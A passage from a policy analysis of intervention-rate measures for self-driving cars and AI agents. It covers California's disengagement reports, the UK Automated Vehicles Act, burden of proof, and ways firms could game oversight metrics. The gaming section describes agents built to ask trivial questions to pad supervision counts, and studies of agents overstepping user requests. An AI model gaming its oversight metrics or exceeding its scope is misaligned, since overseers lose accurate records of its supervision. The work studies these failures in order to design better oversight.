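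An auditor could have compared a random sample of driving logs and video with the company's disengagement report. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, proposed a similar approach in which regulators would review large volumes of raw video to understand why cars disengaged. Such an audit would have cost more than collecting forms, but it could have revealed both unreported takeovers and moments when the driver should have taken over.

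### The case for publishing the figures anyway

The usual reply to these criticisms was that nothing better existed. Claims Journal called the reports the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. No equivalent federal rules existed, and Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they required no disclosure. Apart from the California reports, companies mostly released footage of controlled demonstrations and the occasional safety report, which Fenwick compares to promotional material.

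The reports were still useful for showing who was testing and how much. For example, 34 permit holders did no testing on California's public roads in 2020. The reports also made it harder for a company to claim its cars were nearly ready if its drivers were taking over every few miles.

Companies weren't entirely consistent about the figures. In January 2020, Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements provide any meaningful information about readiness for commercial service. A year later, Cruise advertised its 28,520 miles per disengagement in a blog post, and added that it had had no reportable disengagements in the last three months of 2020.

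This reply justifies publishing some data, but not ranking companies by it. The DMV repeatedly said that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. But it published each company's disengagement count and mileage, so anyone could rank them, and the disclaimer had little effect.

### How Tesla's miles stayed out of the reports

The reporting duty covered only cars that met the definition of SAE Level 3, 4 or 5, in which the system does all the driving while switched on. The rules excluded driver-assistance systems that need a person's constant control or active monitoring. Tesla classed its system, including the version it sold as "Full Self-Driving", as Level 2, so its customers' miles never appeared in the reports.

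Tesla held a testing permit, and for 2019 it reported one drive of about 12 miles around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. It reported no testing for 2020. VentureBeat cites an estimate that Tesla owners had driven nearly 2 billion miles with Autopilot on. That figure isn't limited to California or to one year, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the 2.9 million miles that all permit holders reported for 2019.

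The classification was defensible, since Tesla's customers did have to watch the road, but it had the perverse result that California collected disengagement data from cars with trained test drivers and not from cars supervised by untrained customers. Those customers were also helping to develop a more autonomous system, since Tesla trained its software on data from their cars and said it was working towards full self-driving.

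The new rules make it easier to challenge a company's classification of its system as Level 2. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines autonomous vehicles to include those "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. The DMV can use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle was designed with that goal, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. If a company labels a system Level 2 but tells investors that it will soon drive itself, the DMV may use those statements as evidence that the vehicle is autonomous.

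This might not cover a system like Tesla's. The same definition describes the vehicle as capable of operating without a person's control or monitoring, and a company could argue that its current product isn't. The order doesn't name Tesla or any other company.

### What the state used the numbers for

No permit seems to have depended on a cut-off for disengagement rates. The old rules let the DMV refuse or suspend a testing permit if a company broke the rules or posed an unreasonable risk to the public, but didn't mention a disengagement rate as a ground for either. A company applying for a deployment permit had to report its test miles, testing methods and collisions, but not its disengagements. The DMV then had to be satisfied that the cars were safe, and a very high disengagement rate might have influenced that judgement.

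The DMV described the reports as a way to learn about each permit holder's activities. In practice, they affected companies' reputations more than their permits. Koopman suggests that a company's next round of funding might depend on its figures. If that put pressure on test drivers, a legal cut-off would probably have increased it, because a company could then have lost its permit over a few takeovers.

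### What replaced the reports in 2026

The California DMV's draft rules of April 2025 kept disengagement reporting, and the industry objected to expanding it. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* shows that the department supported replacing disengagement reporting by the December revision. The DMV explained that it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety, because they often happen for routine or discretionary reasons. The state approved the final rules on 28 April 2026.

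Companies must now report several things instead:

- **System failures.** When a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, the company must include it in a monthly report.
- **Immobilizations.** Companies must report when a driverless car becomes immobilized, and whether a person had to drive it, either on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking.** In testing, a company must report when a car in autonomous mode brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). This applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.
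- **Miles, crashes and violations.** Companies must report miles monthly, submit the crash reports that they file with the federal regulator, and pass on notices that police issue when their cars break traffic laws.

The February release said the reports on system failures, immobilizations and miles would cover commercial deployment as well as testing, which would close one of the largest gaps in the old data. Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to start the new monthly reports, so it is too early to compare a full year's figures. Teamsters California has sued the DMV over the new rules, but CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) describes a dispute about permits for driverless heavy trucks, not reporting.

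The new reports fix some of the old problems. For each system failure, they must include a plain-language description and a cause from a standard list, such as a software issue, weather or construction. They must also give coordinates accurate to about 11 metres, so an analyst can see what kind of road the car was on. But the monthly mileage return, as the DMV describes it, separates miles by permit type, not road type, so failure rates for city streets may still be impossible to calculate.

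Test drivers should feel less pressure, since a purely precautionary takeover no longer counts. However, the company now has more discretion to call a takeover precautionary. Suppose a driver intervenes because the car is passing too close to a cyclist. If engineers find a faulty sensor, the company must report a system failure. If the software worked as designed but the design left too little room, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV can request more information about reported failures, but it would have to learn of unreported ones before it could ask about them.

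Hard braking is much less open to dispute, because a computer can identify it from the car's speed. But it measures how the car behaves, not how much human help the car needs. The new list therefore has no replacement for the overall count of safety-related takeovers by test drivers that the state has given up.

The new rules set numerical cut-offs for permits in miles, not interventions. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and for another 50,000 miles without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. For heavy vehicles, each phase is 500,000 miles. A company whose drivers took over as often as Toyota's did in 2020 could complete the first 50,000 miles with about 21,000 takeovers.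 It would still have to convince the DMV with a safety case, and any judgement about those takeovers would now have to be made at that stage.

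## Setting legal cut-offs on a graded measure

California collected disengagement rates for over a decade without specifying what would follow from any particular rate. To regulate with an intervention rate, a legislature has to specify which duties apply at which rates. It must choose how sharply those duties increase as the rate changes, how much data is enough to classify a firm, and whether a firm gets the benefit of the doubt when the data are unclear.

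### One cut-off, several bands or a continuous schedule

A legislature can impose the whole duty at a single cut-off, divide the scale into bands with progressively heavier duties, or make the duty vary continuously with the rate. Suppose a tool-AI law sets a floor of 10 interventions per 100 tasks. A firm runs 100,000 tasks a year, and each intervention takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, which costs £5. Each additional intervention per 100 tasks therefore costs the firm £5,000 a year. Each version of the law described below would cost a firm with no interventions £20,000 a year.

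| Form | Duty | Firms that save money by raising their rate | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | £20,000 audit for any firm below 10 | Those between 6 and 10 | 4 points |
| Four bands | £5,000 of extra checks below each of 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5 | Those less than 1 point below a step | 1 point |
| Continuous schedule | Fee of £2,000 for each point below 10 | None | None |

If firms' intervention rates are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the single cut-off and the bands lead the same number of firms to change their rates, but the bands cause only a quarter as many extra interventions because no firm has to change its rate much to reach the next step. Extra interventions may be welcome under a floor if the clerks really examine the work, but a steep step under a ceiling gives firms a reason not to correct their agents.

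The continuous schedule doesn't change anyone's behaviour here because £2,000 a point is less than the extra supervision would cost. At £6,000 a point, every firm below 10 would raise its rate to 10. The regulator therefore has to estimate what an extra point of supervision is worth to the public, which is hard to do well.

Many duties, such as installing a kill switch, can't vary continuously with the intervention rate. Bands of rates, each with its own duties, are probably the best general choice, with continuous schedules for fees, insurance and the size of audit samples.

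### Clustering on the favourable side

In tax economics, a notch is a point where a tiny change in behaviour causes a jump in tax. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the example of a US tax credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could get back 50% of up to $2,000 in savings, but with one more dollar of income they got only 20%, so that dollar could cost them $600.

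In theory, taxpayers bunch on the favourable side of a notch and leave a gap on the other side, where earning less would give them more money after tax. In Pakistan, researchers found bunching but also many people in the range that should have been empty. They were mostly wage earners, who can't adjust their incomes as easily as the self-employed. Firms would also find it hard to hit an intervention rate exactly, so they would probably aim slightly above a floor and form a looser cluster.

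Notches can give a large reward for a trivial improvement and none for a substantial one. The US tax on cars with poor fuel economy jumps by about $800 on average when a car's rating drops from, say, 17.5 to 17.4 miles per gallon. A manufacturer with a car at 17.4 therefore has a strong incentive to add a tenth of a mile per gallon, but one with a car at 17.5 would save no tax by making the same improvement. Slemrod and a colleague estimated that such notches rewarded manufacturers with an average of $4,720 per mile per gallon, compared with an ideal figure of about $800. They calculated that the resulting improvements cost more than they were worth to society.

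Companies also design new products to fit tax categories. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, companies soon sold a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. If a law counts an agent as a tool whenever it asks for at least one approval per task, developers will probably build agents that ask for exactly one.

Even so, *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) shows that notches are generally part of the best tax system available when the government has only a limited set of instruments. Slemrod adds that a notch confines disputes to cases near the line, though it raises the stakes in those cases. In the example above, a firm at 9.9 has £20,000 at stake under the single cut-off and £5,000 under the bands, but the bands give three more groups of firms something to dispute.

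### Setting the numbers before or after firms act

A legislature could avoid numbers and require "adequate human supervision". In law and economics, this is called a standard, while "at least 10 interventions per 100 tasks" is a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

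Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to research the right number in advance. They take less work to apply, because under a standard every firm has to guess what a court will think and the court has to decide each case separately. A rule is therefore worth writing when the behaviour it covers is common, and a standard is better for unusual cases. It would be worth writing a rule for thousands of firms that use similar agents to handle invoices, but probably not for a single experimental agent in a nuclear laboratory.

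Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how finely a law distinguishes between cases is separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can have one cut-off or twenty bands, and a court applying a standard can consider two factors or a dozen. So moving from a pass/fail test to a graded measure doesn't by itself make the law more predictable. For example, if a graded law required supervision "in proportion to autonomy", firms would have to guess in every case how much supervision was enough.

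AI changes so quickly that a cut-off written into a statute could be obsolete before the first court case. The legislature could instead define the measure and the kinds of duty in the statute, and let the regulator set the cut-offs each year before they apply. Firms would still know the cut-offs in advance, and the regulator could correct a bad one without a new law.

### What three interventions in 300 tasks can prove

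An observed intervention rate is only an estimate of the underlying rate. Suppose people intervene three times while an agent does 300 tasks, a rate of 1 per 100. If interventions occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 100. There would be only a 2.5% chance of three or more interventions if the underlying rate were 0.2, and of three or fewer if it were 2.9.

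Even a record with no interventions leaves some uncertainty about an agent's true rate. An agent that averages 1 intervention per 100 tasks has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without any. A firm whose agent has done so can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the agent's rate is below about 1 per 100.

Real interventions often cluster, since one faulty update can cause all three in an afternoon. When they do, these figures understate the uncertainty.

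### Who has to prove what

With so much uncertainty, the burden of proof can matter more than the cut-off. Suppose the law sets a ceiling of 2 interventions per 100 tasks, the regulator has records of 300 tasks, and the party with the burden of proof must make its case with 95% confidence.

| Interventions in 300 tasks | If the firm must prove its rate is below 2 per 100 | If the regulator must prove it is above 2 per 100 |
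|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Firm wins | Firm wins |
| 2 to 10 | Regulator wins | Firm wins |
| 11 or more | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |

On the same evidence, the firm with three interventions loses if it bears the burden of proof and wins if the regulator bears it. Either choice will often produce the wrong result. With the burden on the firm, an agent with an underlying rate of 1 per 100, half the ceiling, would fail about 80% of the time. With the burden on the regulator, an agent with an underlying rate of 3 per 100, above the ceiling, would pass about 71% of the time.

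More data narrows the range in which the burden of proof decides the case. With 3,000 tasks, that range is 48 to 73 interventions, or about 1.6 to 2.4 per 100 tasks. If an agent's underlying rate is 1 per 100, about 1,300 tasks give a roughly 90% chance of proving that the rate is below the ceiling. Some agents complete that many tasks in a morning, while others take several years, so small users should be able to pool their records with those of similar users of the same agent.

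The regulator could also accept weaker proof, such as the "more likely than not" test that civil courts use. The burden of proof would then matter only when the count was close to six, but more agents above the ceiling would get permits.

A firm applying for a permit should usually bear the burden of proof, because it holds the records and can run more tests. If the regulator wants to revoke a permit, there is a stronger case for making it prove that the agent is over the ceiling. But the regulator should be able to suspend the permit while it collects more data, since proof may take months and a dangerous agent can do a lot of harm in that time.

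### What else the rule has to specify

A cut-off of 2 per 100 means little unless the law specifies which tasks it applies to. The regulator could require a test on a fixed set, such as 1,500 invoices, 150 of them in foreign currencies. Or it could use a firm's separate rates for easy and hard tasks to calculate its overall rate on a standard mix, so that the firm wouldn't look worse for taking on harder work.

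The operator's skill matters too, because Anthropic's usage data suggest that experts prompt a coding agent less often per action than novices do. A developer who tests an agent with its own engineers may get a lower intervention rate than its customers will. Tests for an intervention ceiling should use people with about as much training as the customers' staff will have.

An averaging period of a month may contain too few tasks, while a period of a year can hide a recent deterioration. If an agent needs 1 intervention per 100 tasks for nine months and then 4 per 100 for three months after an update, its annual average is 1.75, so it passes under a ceiling of 2 even though its current rate is twice the ceiling.

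A fixed year also encourages people to move events across its boundary. According to Slemrod, Wall Street firms increased the share of bonuses they paid at year-end from about a third to about two thirds when the top US income tax rate rose in 1993. A rolling average weakens this incentive because work moved from December to January stays in the calculation. The regulator should also start a new average after any major change to the agent.

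Rare, high-stakes tasks need separate treatment. Suppose an agent sends 990 meeting reminders without needing correction and makes 10 large payments, all of which a clerk has to correct. Its intervention rate is only 1% overall but 100% for payments. Ten payments are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, so even a separate cut-off for payments might be unreliable.

The law also needs a rule for moving between bands, because a borderline agent will otherwise move back and forth by chance. If the floor is 10 per 100 tasks, an agent that does 300 tasks a quarter and has an underlying rate of exactly 10 will fall below the floor in nearly half of all quarters. The regulator could move an agent into the stricter band when its rate drops below 10, but let it leave only when its rate reaches 12. The agent in this example would then qualify to leave by chance in only about one quarter in six.

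Finally, the law has to say whether the developer or the deployer (the firm that uses the agent) is responsible. A developer can test how much supervision its agent needs on standard tasks, but often can't see how much its customers provide. It would make sense for the developer to answer for the test results and the deployer for the logs. The UK has chosen a similar division for self-driving vehicles.

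### Legal roles in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a self-driving test instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle satisfies the test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The official explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), add that a vehicle is not autonomous if someone has to watch it to keep it safe or legal.

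Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the self-driving test depends on whether someone must monitor the car, not on how often they intervene. A car that requires constant attention fails even if its driver hasn't touched the wheel for a year. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* gives "hands off, eyes on" steering as an example of a feature that should fail. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* reads the test as corresponding to SAE Levels 3 to 5.

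The test is pass/fail, but a vehicle can pass in some places and conditions and fail in others. For example, a car might pass only on motorways in daylight. The Secretary of State, the government minister responsible, must specify those limits when authorising the vehicle. The regulator can extend a car's permission one type of road at a time, which gives it some of the flexibility of a graded measure without requiring it to calculate a rate.

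The authorisation also assigns each feature to one of two modes. A "user-in-charge" feature drives for only part of a journey, so the vehicle needs someone who can drive the rest. A "no-user-in-charge" feature can complete a whole journey without anyone in the vehicle who can take over, as an airport shuttle might. These modes do not correspond to the SAE levels. A Level 4 motorway feature that never needs a person to intervene would still be a user-in-charge feature if a person had to drive from the motorway to the office.

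The mode determines who is responsible for what:

- The authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test, and is legally responsible for how it drives itself.
- The user-in-charge is in the vehicle and able to take control. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she generally commits no offence through the way it drives while the feature is on.
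- A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys without a user-in-charge.

When the car needs the user-in-charge to take over, it may issue a "transition demand" with a time limit. The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that she has enough time to prepare, that the car drives safely in the meantime and that it can cope if she doesn't respond. She can become liable for the driving once the time runs out. Counting transition demands would show how often the car needs her to take over, whereas these requirements cover what happens when it does, including if she is asleep.

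The safety requirement is less precise. A vehicle must be "acceptably safe", judged by principles that Parliament has to approve. The government must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In Kaplow's terms the requirement is a standard, although the principles will give it some content in advance.

The standard of proof depends on what the government wants to do. To authorise a vehicle, the Secretary of State must believe that it passes the test. To withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement, the minister must normally be satisfied that the company has broken a requirement, that the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction or that it no longer passes the test. Suspicion of any of these is enough to suspend the authorisation while the government investigates. An AI regulator could apply the same standards to a company in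 the disputed range of the table above.

The government can also require companies to collect and share information if it states the purpose, so it could ask for intervention rates. There is no record yet of how the scheme works in practice. At the end of May 2026, the official text still marked the part of the Act containing the test as prospective, meaning not yet fully in force.

### A risk-tiering framework for agents

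Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, link an agent's autonomy directly to the controls it should have. The framework is a self-assessment for organisations, not a law. A user picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and human supervision. These inputs place the agent in one of three tiers:

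| Tier | Autonomy levels | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Low risk | 1 and 2 | Documentation, audit logs, basic human oversight |
| 2: Medium risk | 3 and 4 | Kill switch, limits on behaviour, closer monitoring |
| 3: High risk | 5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

A score of 3 on any dimension, not just autonomy, puts the agent in the top tier, whatever its other scores. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They acknowledge that this rule could discourage useful products, and mention software that hospitals in the UK's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features.

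Liu and colleagues' framework is less graded than it appears, because an agent's risk tier depends only on its highest score and its autonomy level. An agent is low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension, and a single 2 makes it at least medium-risk. They say that an average score of 1.5 separates low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but any agent with an average of 1.5 or more has at least one score above 1, so the average never changes the result.

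Very few agents are likely to be in the low-risk tier. Liu and colleagues score seven kinds of agent as illustrations, and rate four as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. An autocomplete tool that only suggests code is rated medium-risk because it remembers the current session and can see confidential files, even though the framework's own guide expects such tools to be low-risk.

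Scoring is also subjective, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The written definition gives an agent with full authority to carry out transactions a 3 for action authority, but the illustration gives transaction agents a 1, the score for systems that only read or advise. A 3 would move an agent that can pay invoices by itself from medium-risk to high-risk. If the tier carried legal duties, a firm would have a strong incentive to choose the lower score.

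An assessment can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues tell users to repeat it when the agent's capabilities, tools or setting change, but supervision can decline even when these stay the same. A regulator could also treat a fall in the recorded intervention rate, or in the time people spend reviewing, as a reason to reassess the agent.

### Anthropic's objection to mandates

In a February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic argued that it was too early for governments to mandate specific ways of supervising agents. It said a rule that people must approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It preferred to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

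The argument relies on the pattern described earlier, in which experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. If this is also good supervision, a required minimum number of approvals would force them back to a beginner's method. Anthropic also argues that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release can't fully describe it. As a developer of agents, Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that slow agents down, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

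The best reply is that a regulator can't tell whether people are in a position to intervene without some record of what they do. A firm can appoint a supervisor, give her a stop button and assign her 500 agents. On paper she can intervene, but a regulator might see from the logs that she hasn't stopped or corrected anything in six months. Anthropic's own study supports this reply. In it, Anthropic calls for better monitoring of agents after release and says that many of its findings could not have come from testing beforehand.

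The evidence also comes mostly from programming. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before releasing it. It adds that in other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A bank clerk who interrupts an agent after a payment goes out may be too late. The habits of experienced programmers are therefore weak evidence against requiring approvals in a bank.

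The objection is strong against minimum numbers of interventions, especially if routine approvals count, but it hardly applies to a duty to report interventions. A firm that reports approvals, interruptions and corrections separately can still supervise its agents however it likes. Anthropic wants the science of measurement to mature before governments choose a method, and these reports would help develop it. If governments collected no data until then, they could wait a long time.

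Reporting can still influence behaviour, as it may have with California's test drivers. A regulator could reduce this effect by keeping the reports confidential at first and attaching no penalty to any rate. Reporting also burdens deployers, so the regulator could exempt those that use agents very little.

Anthropic's preferred test could become a binding minimum. A regulator could require that someone be able to stop any agent within a minute, and verify this with unannounced drills. Firms would still be free to choose how they supervise, and inspectors would have a definite standard to check.

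### When a pass/fail line is better

A pass/fail line is better when a single mistake can do serious, irreversible harm. If an agent can delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records, an average of only two interventions per 100 tasks does not protect patients from one mistaken deletion. The law should require a person to approve the deletion.

A firm line is also better for rare disasters because their rate is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a catastrophic mistake less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company would need about 30,000 tasks without one. Few companies could collect that much evidence before the first disaster, and the agent might change several times while they did.

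A legal cut-off should usually apply to individual actions rather than to the whole agent. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only about 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would stop a typical agent about eight times in 1,000 actions. Exempting irreversible actions that do little harm, such as sending a customer an unwanted email, would reduce that further. Reviewers are also more likely to read the requests if they get eight instead of 1,000.

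A fixed requirement also works better for safeguards that are either present or absent, such as a working off-switch, and for duties that begin before an agent has done any work. It is often better for small deployers too. A dentist whose agent handles 300 bookings a year will never have enough data to calculate a precise intervention rate, but she can easily follow a rule that the agent must not cancel an operation without asking her.

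## How the measures could be gamed and how to check them

A firm that fails to meet a cut-off can change how it supervises its agents, but changing what its logs show is usually much cheaper. Firms will want to raise their reported intervention rates if the rule sets a minimum and lower them if it sets a maximum.

### Padding under an intervention floor

Suppose the floor is 10 interventions per 100 tasks, a firm runs 100,000 tasks a year, and a real intervention costs £5 in clerk's time. A firm with no interventions would need 10,000 a year to meet the floor, which would cost £50,000 if they were real. A contractor on £12 an hour who clicks "approve" 1,000 times an hour could supply the same number for £120.

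The firm could also have its own staff click a "Continue?" prompt on every tenth task. At two seconds a click, this adds 10 interventions per 100 tasks but only 20 seconds of human time, so it barely affects human minutes per agent hour. To inflate that measure, the firm would have to pay people to leave a review screen open.

If the regulator gives approvals no weight, the firm could train its agent to ask trivial questions, such as whether to save an invoice as a PDF, or to leave small typos for someone to correct. Trivial questions are the hardest padding to police because the clerk really did answer them. They could also make an agent that works well alone look like one that needs a consultant (Level 3 in Feng and colleagues' scheme).

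### Evidence that approvals can be empty

Almost no rules reward padding yet, so there is little record of firms doing it. But there is good evidence that people approve ordinary prompts without reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 commands if only three were bad, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to something they have read.

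In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real engineers would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. But even if real engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

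Developers report similar habits. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. So even if a firm reviews its code thoroughly, an inspector can't assume that anyone reads the agent's commands, which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the code. The sample wasn't representative, and people may understate their own carelessness.

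In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or reject every action approved 96 of 238 oversteps, or 40%. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 30 of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of oversteps, and 12 people let the agent read private messages.

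Nominal approvals are often the result of poor prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the script. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A log full of nominal approvals is therefore weak evidence that the firm set out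 to cheat.

#### Automation bias

Reviewers who do look at the work may still defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

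*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The mammogram study is a counterexample, but the pattern suggests that regulators should test a firm's own reviewers on their actual work instead of assuming a rate from the literature.

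Warning reviewers about automation bias is probably not enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the output. But in a trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose advice had none.

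### Suppression and relabelling under a ceiling

A firm under a ceiling on its intervention rate can tell staff to intervene less, as critics feared California's self-driving companies might do with their test drivers. It can also lower the rate less visibly by making corrections more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for emissions figures from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A firm could therefore lower its intervention rate by requiring a form for every correction, and the requirement would look like careful record-keeping.

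If the measure counts approvals as interventions, a firm can also lower its count by switching off the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Those users mostly want to get on with their work. In the small user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. A firm could impose the same settings on all its staff, and an inspector who read only the product's default settings would still classify the agent as one that asks first.

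Relabelling changes the record of supervision without changing the supervision itself. If clerks correct an agent 40 times in 1,000 tasks and the ceiling is 20, the firm can pass by recording half of the corrections as "customer changed the requirements". Under a weighted score, it might record a takeover as a hint, which counts for less. It might also close each task in the log as soon as the agent finishes, so that when a clerk fixes the invoice ten minutes later, the fix is logged as a new task.

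Discouraging corrections does more harm than relabeling them, because more mistakes reach customers. When a firm relabels its corrections, the agent gets a permit it doesn't qualify for, but its mistakes still get fixed.

### Tricks that work in either direction

A firm can change its intervention rate by changing what it counts as a task. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices and clerks intervene 50 times. If each invoice is a task, the rate is 5 per 100 tasks. If the firm counts reading, matching and paying an invoice as three tasks, the rate falls to 1.7, which would meet a maximum of 2. If it counts each batch of 50 invoices as one task, the rate rises to 250, which would meet almost any minimum. The regulator can prevent most of this by tying a task to an outcome that outsiders can see, such as one payment to one supplier.

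*Choosing easy tasks.* The same firm could also lower its intervention rate from 5 to 1.7 by having its agent send 2,000 automatic reminders that nobody needs to correct. If the rule set a minimum rate, the firm could add a compulsory click to each reminder to get credit for supervising work that hardly needed it. Using a standard mix of tasks removes this incentive, as long as the firm can't label easy tasks as hard.

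People can lower an intervention count by moving their input into the agent's instructions. This is good management when a clerk who keeps correcting the currency on invoices adds a sentence about currencies. But if she works out each payment herself and writes "pay Smith Ltd £500 from account B", the agent is hardly working alone, even though the log shows no interventions. In Yan's experiment, one group set four general rules before the day began, such as whether the agent could spend money. Runtime prompts fell by 39% on average, from 18 to 10.9. Total human time, including the time spent setting rules, fell by only about 9%, from 142 to 129 seconds, and that difference could easily have been chance.

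*Using an AI supervisor.* Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have run by default in auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most human approvals. Any count of human approvals would drop sharply then, regardless of whether supervision got better or worse. If a rule set a minimum intervention rate, a firm would instead want every decision by the automated check to count as an approval.

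However, replacing the human with an AI checker can improve safety. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six of those it allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and an AI checker may share blind spots with the agent it checks. Still, a regulator should record AI supervision separately and judge it by its results, because a rule that counted only human supervision could penalize a firm for switching to a safer arrangement.

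The table shows how each trick distorts the four types of measure. For levels, "higher" means that the agent seems more autonomous.

| Trick | Interventions per task | Human minutes per agent hour | Level | Weighted score per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless prompts and paid clickers | Up | Slightly up | Lower | Up, unless approvals weigh zero |
| Trivial questions | Up | Slightly up | Lower | Up, unless answers weigh zero |
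| Discouraging corrections | Down | Down | Usually unchanged | Down |
| Relabelling interventions | Down, if the new label doesn't count | Down, if the firm drops the minutes too | Usually unchanged | Down |
| Splitting tasks | Down | Unchanged | Shares of tasks may shift | Down |
| Merging tasks | Up | Unchanged | Shares of tasks may shift | Up |
| Adding easy tasks without human input | Down | Down | Higher share of autonomous work | Down |
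| Longer instructions | Down | Down, unless writing time counts | Higher | Down |
| AI supervisor | Down if only people count, up if its approvals count | Down | Unchanged if the scheme lets software fill the human's role | Same as the plain count |

Each measure can be gamed in at least one of these ways, but a firm would find it hard to distort several measures at once without making its figures inconsistent. For example, paying people to click through reviews raises the number of reviews far more than the minutes spent on them, so a firm that reported both would show thousands of reviews lasting a few seconds each.

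### Planting known errors

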